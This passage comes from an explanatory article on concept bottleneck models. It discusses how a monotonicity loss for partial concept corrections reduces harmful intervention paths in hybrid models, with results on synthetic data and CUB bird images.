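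This model has no residual and needs no leakage, so removing leakage can't fully solve the problem. It may even remove information that could fix the prediction. After the first concept is corrected, the bottleneck matches that of an image where only the first concept is present, for which 1 is the right answer. A residual that recorded the shadow could distinguish the two images.

$L_{\text{int}}$ considers only the state in which every concept is correct, so it gives this model a perfect score. Verghese and colleagues add a loss for each step along the way. If someone has already corrected the concepts in $S$ and then corrects concept $i$, the loss is

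$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big],$$

where $\ell_S$ is the class loss for one image after correcting $S$. It is zero when the new correction helps or changes nothing. In the shadow example with squared error, the first correction raises the loss from 0 to 1 and incurs a penalty of 1. The second lowers the loss again and incurs none. IntCEM's training also uses sequences of corrections, but it doesn't compare one step with the next in this way.

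There are too many possible steps to check them all, so for each batch of training images, the method draws five, choosing at random how many concepts to correct beforehand and which ones. The new loss can change the residual and the label predictor but not the concept predictions. Without this restriction, training could reduce the penalty by distorting the concepts. In tests on artificial data, removing the restriction made the concept predictions noticeably worse.

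That artificial data had between two and 15 unlabelled concepts and five labelled ones, few enough for Verghese and colleagues to test every set of corrections in every order. Without either loss, 84% of these orders, or paths, passed through a harmful state. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all five concepts reduced the loss on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ cut the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%. On its own, $L_{\text{mono}}$ was less effective than $L_{\text{int}}$ at preventing harm after all five corrections.

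When the unlabelled concepts had more influence on the class, harmful paths were more common and endpoint harm was greater, but the worst partial harm didn't increase.

### How much harm on birds?

For photographs, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 attributes. For each set they trained three hybrid models with 32 free numbers: one without the new losses, one with $L_{\text{int}}$, and one with both losses. They then followed 512 random paths through the corrections.

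With $L_{\text{int}}$ alone, 91.2% of the paths contained at least one harmful state before the end. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ cut this to 51.4%. A path counted as harmful if the average cross-entropy on the test images rose more than 0.00000001 above its starting value at any point, so these percentages include increases too small for a user to notice.

The average harm was small, however. The worst state found on a model's paths raised the cross-entropy by 0.0054 on average with $L_{\text{int}}$ alone and by 0.0004 with both losses. If the model had given the right species a probability of 50%, a rise of 0.0054 would lower it to about 49.7%, and a rise of 0.0004 to 49.98%. These are averages over the test set, so predictions for a few birds could worsen much more if corrections helped the others.

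The benefits of correcting were just as small. Without the new losses, correcting all 50 concepts raised the cross-entropy by 0.0198. With $L_{\text{int}}$, the same corrections lowered it by 0.0019, which would move a probability of 50% to about 50.1%, a small gain for checking 50 properties of a bird. These models evidently base their predictions mostly on the residual.

The labels may be part of the reason. Verghese and colleagues used CUB's labels for individual photographs, on which annotators often disagreed, while Espinosa Zarlenga used the majority vote for each species in his main experiments. He also gave $L_{\text{int}}$ five times as much weight in his hybrid models, so his much larger gains don't contradict the October results.

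The weak response also makes the success of $L_{\text{mono}}$ harder to interpret. A label predictor that ignored the concepts would never take a harmful or a helpful step. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78% with all three kinds of training, but that doesn't rule out a shift toward ignoring the concepts, because the residual could supply the accuracy. The same ambiguity arose in 2022 with CEMs that withstood a few wrong answers. Knowing how much good corrections still improve predictions helps in judging a loss like this one.

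The random paths may also exaggerate how often real users would encounter harmful states. Each step corrects only one attribute, so a wing can briefly be labelled both red, by a person, and black, by the model. Correcting all the colours of a wing together would avoid this. The group acknowledges that some states on its paths are implausible and suggests favouring plausible ones in future training.

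### How far apart the two sides are

The October theorem undermines the June paper less than it may seem to, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage alone can't make a model respond well to corrections. The response also depends on the label predictor, and he gave the hybrid model as an example of one that may satisfy both conditions and still not respond. He also co-wrote the October paper. The theorem adds that a model can fail even when its label predictor is almost the best possible for the inputs it receives before corrections. The model in the proof fails because the residual describes $U$ relative to the predicted concept, and a correction changes the concept without updating the residual.

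Critics of leakage have also moved towards a compromise. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that a future version of their model could keep the concept scores free of leakage and use an extra variable for information that the concepts lack. That is close to a hybrid model, the design in which Verghese and colleagues found the harmful paths. Removing leakage from the concept scores would remove one cause of harm, but the label predictor would still have to learn how to combine a corrected concept with an extra variable that hasn't changed.

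It is more useful to ask how a model behaves after the first few corrections than whether it leaks. The case for training on partial corrections is fairly strong, since training with $L_{\text{int}}$ never exposes the label predictor to a partially corrected bottleneck. The bird results make $L_{\text{mono}}$ look promising but unproven.

The October experiments tested only hybrid models, so it is unknown how much of this applies to CEMs. In a CEM, a correction also replaces some of the extra information, which a hybrid leaves fixed. But the other concepts' vectors stay the same, and they could act as the residual in the theorem. Training with RandInt exposes a CEM to many partly corrected bottlenecks, which should make harmful steps rarer than in a model trained only with $L_{\text{int}}$.

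The definition of harm assumes that each correction sets the chosen concepts to their true values and leaves the rest alone. But when a person confirms onions in a HiCEM, the published rule also sets carrots to "absent", which may be false. A loss like $L_{\text{mono}}$ could penalise that step if it made the recipe prediction worse, but training might then teach the label predictor to work around the rule without fixing the rule itself. The average curves that Hill and colleagues reported can also hide harmful steps on individual paths.
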